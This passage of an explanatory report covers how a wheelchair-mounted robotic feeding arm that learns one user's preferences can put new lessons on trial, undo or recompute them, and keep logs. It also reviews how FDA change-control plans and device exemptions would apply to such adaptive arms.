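Replay can't show whether she likes the result, so a new lesson should start on trial. The robot uses it, tells her before the first delivery that something has changed, and keeps the old version ready. The less reliably she objects, the longer the trial needs to be. If she would push against a wrong lesson at 40% of deliveries, about 8% of wrong lessons would get through five deliveries without a push. If she would push at only 10%, 59% would get through. As with a held correction, deliveries when she is tired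 should count for less. At the end the robot can ask once whether to keep the change, and if she doesn't answer, the change stays in use but remains on trial.

Undoing the latest lesson should take one press of a switch or one short phrase. The robot saves a numbered version of her profile before every change, so it only has to load the previous one. An accidental press does little harm if a second press brings the newer version back. But the robot has to check any restored version against the current safety limits. An old profile may date from before her therapist slowed the tilt of the cup, and an undo shouldn't bring back the faster tilt.

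Removing an older lesson takes more care. Suppose the gate fails to block the jerk from the first example, so the height weight falls from 0.20 to 0.14 and the planned height rises to 43 cm. At the next delivery she pushes the cup down to 30 cm, which raises the weight by 0.13 to 0.27 and lowers the planned height to 36.5 cm. A week later her therapist spots the jerk in the log and, with her agreement, removes the lesson learned from it.

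If the robot adds back the 0.06 that the jerk took away, the weight becomes 0.33 and the cup travels at 33.5 cm. But without the jerk, her push would have started from 40 cm and raised the weight by only 0.10, to 0.30, so the cup would travel at 35 cm. Part of her push made up for the jerk, and adding back the 0.06 counts that part twice. Instead, the robot has to return to the version before the jerk and recompute every later lesson, which it can do only if the log records where she put the cup, not just how much the height changed.

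For each input, the log should record the corrected path, the time, who probably gave it, the score and threshold at each check, the outcome, and the weights before and after. It should also include the software version, since an updated gate may score the same push differently. The log becomes a detailed history of one person's spasms, fatigue and habits, so she should decide who can read it.

### What regulators ask of devices that change

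A medical device normally reaches the US market in a fixed form, and a manufacturer that later makes a significant change has to submit the change for review. A 2022 law lets the manufacturer instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without new submissions. The plans are optional, and the guidance on them is not binding.

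A plan has three parts, which would translate to a learning arm roughly as follows.

| Part of the plan | What it might contain for the arm |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which weights can change, how far and how often |
| Modification protocol | Replay tests, pass marks, how the user hears of a change, how to roll it back |
| Impact assessment | What could go wrong with each change, and with all of them together |

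The manufacturer also has to state whether changes happen automatically or after human review, and whether they are the same on every device or vary by site or patient. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the 2025 edition keeps both distinctions. The arm's lessons would mostly be automatic and different for each user, the more demanding combination. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on the range of updates, much like protected constraints. It also lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether users can opt out of an update and whether there is a plan to return devices to an earlier version.

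The closest of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. Even in that example, the manufacturer retrains the software for particular sites and tests the result before anyone uses it. An FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

An assistive arm will usually fall outside this system, because there is no submission to attach a plan to. The FDA's recall record lists the Jaco as a powered "external limb component", the category for parts of artificial limbs, although the arm is mounted on a wheelchair. Under the rule for that category, *External limb prosthetic component* in the US federal regulations (eCFR), these devices are in the lowest risk class and don't normally need FDA review before sale. *Wheelchair Mounted Robotic Arm Devices*, from the insurer Molina Healthcare,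 describes wheelchair-mounted arms in general the same way. The FDA's current guidance (2025) covers only devices that go through one of its three review routes. In a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff added that a plan needs a type of submission on which the FDA makes an affirmative decision.

An arm that learns might fall outside the exemption, whose limits are set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Medicine Devices* (2017). A manufacturer must still notify the FDA if its device has a different intended use from others of its type, or works by a "different fundamental scientific technology". The regulation's examples of such a technology are a surgical tool that cuts with a laser instead of a blade, and a test that uses DNA probes instead of a culture. A learning arm still moves with the same motors and joints, so its software seems more like a new method of control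 than a different fundamental technology. But the exemption also covers only characteristics that already exist, or are reasonably foreseeable, in devices of that type, and it isn't obvious that these include changing its own behaviour near somebody's face. A manufacturer would be wise to ask the FDA, which has a programme for early questions, before assuming that the exemption applies.

By contrast, the FDA puts some similar devices, artificial arms with several powered joints, in the middle risk class and requires a submission for them, which could include a change control plan. A person with a prosthesis that learns might therefore get more regulatory protection than someone with a learning arm on a wheelchair, even if both arms learned in the same way.

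Devices in the exempt category are also exempt from most of the FDA's manufacturing quality rules, except those on records and complaints. Complaints are unlikely to reveal bad lessons. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists only 12 problem reports for the Jaco's whole product category from 2022 to 2026, and a user whose cup arrives 3 cm too high will probably put up with it.

A manufacturer that doesn't need a change control plan could still write one for its own use, but it would need to adapt the testing requirements. The FDA wants test data that represent everyone who will use the device, generally collected at several sites. Such data are suitable for testing whether the gate recognises accidents. But the right height for one woman's cup depends only on what she wants, so each lesson needs testing with the person it is for.

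### How often people reverse changes at home

Knowing how often users reverse personalised changes at home would help a designer decide how strict to make the gate and how long a trial should last, but none of the following sources gives a rate. In the *FEAST* home study, one user had to reverse a wrong change, but the study covered only two people over five days, too little to show how often this happens. Kashyap and colleagues report gains in independence and control from another feeding robot, which researchers tried in homes, offices and cafeterias. For wheelchair-mounted arms, the insurer Anthem found one uncontrolled study of 31 people, a series of seven cases and some individual case reports. These dealt mainly with whether people could carry out tasks.

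A manufacturer will probably have to collect the figure itself. It could measure the share of accepted changes that each user undoes, or pushes against, within a month. A low share could mean that the lessons were good or that the user found the undo switch too hard to use. To tell these apart, a tester could occasionally introduce a harmless change that the user has agreed to look out for, such as carrying a cup 5 cm too high, and see whether she can reverse it.
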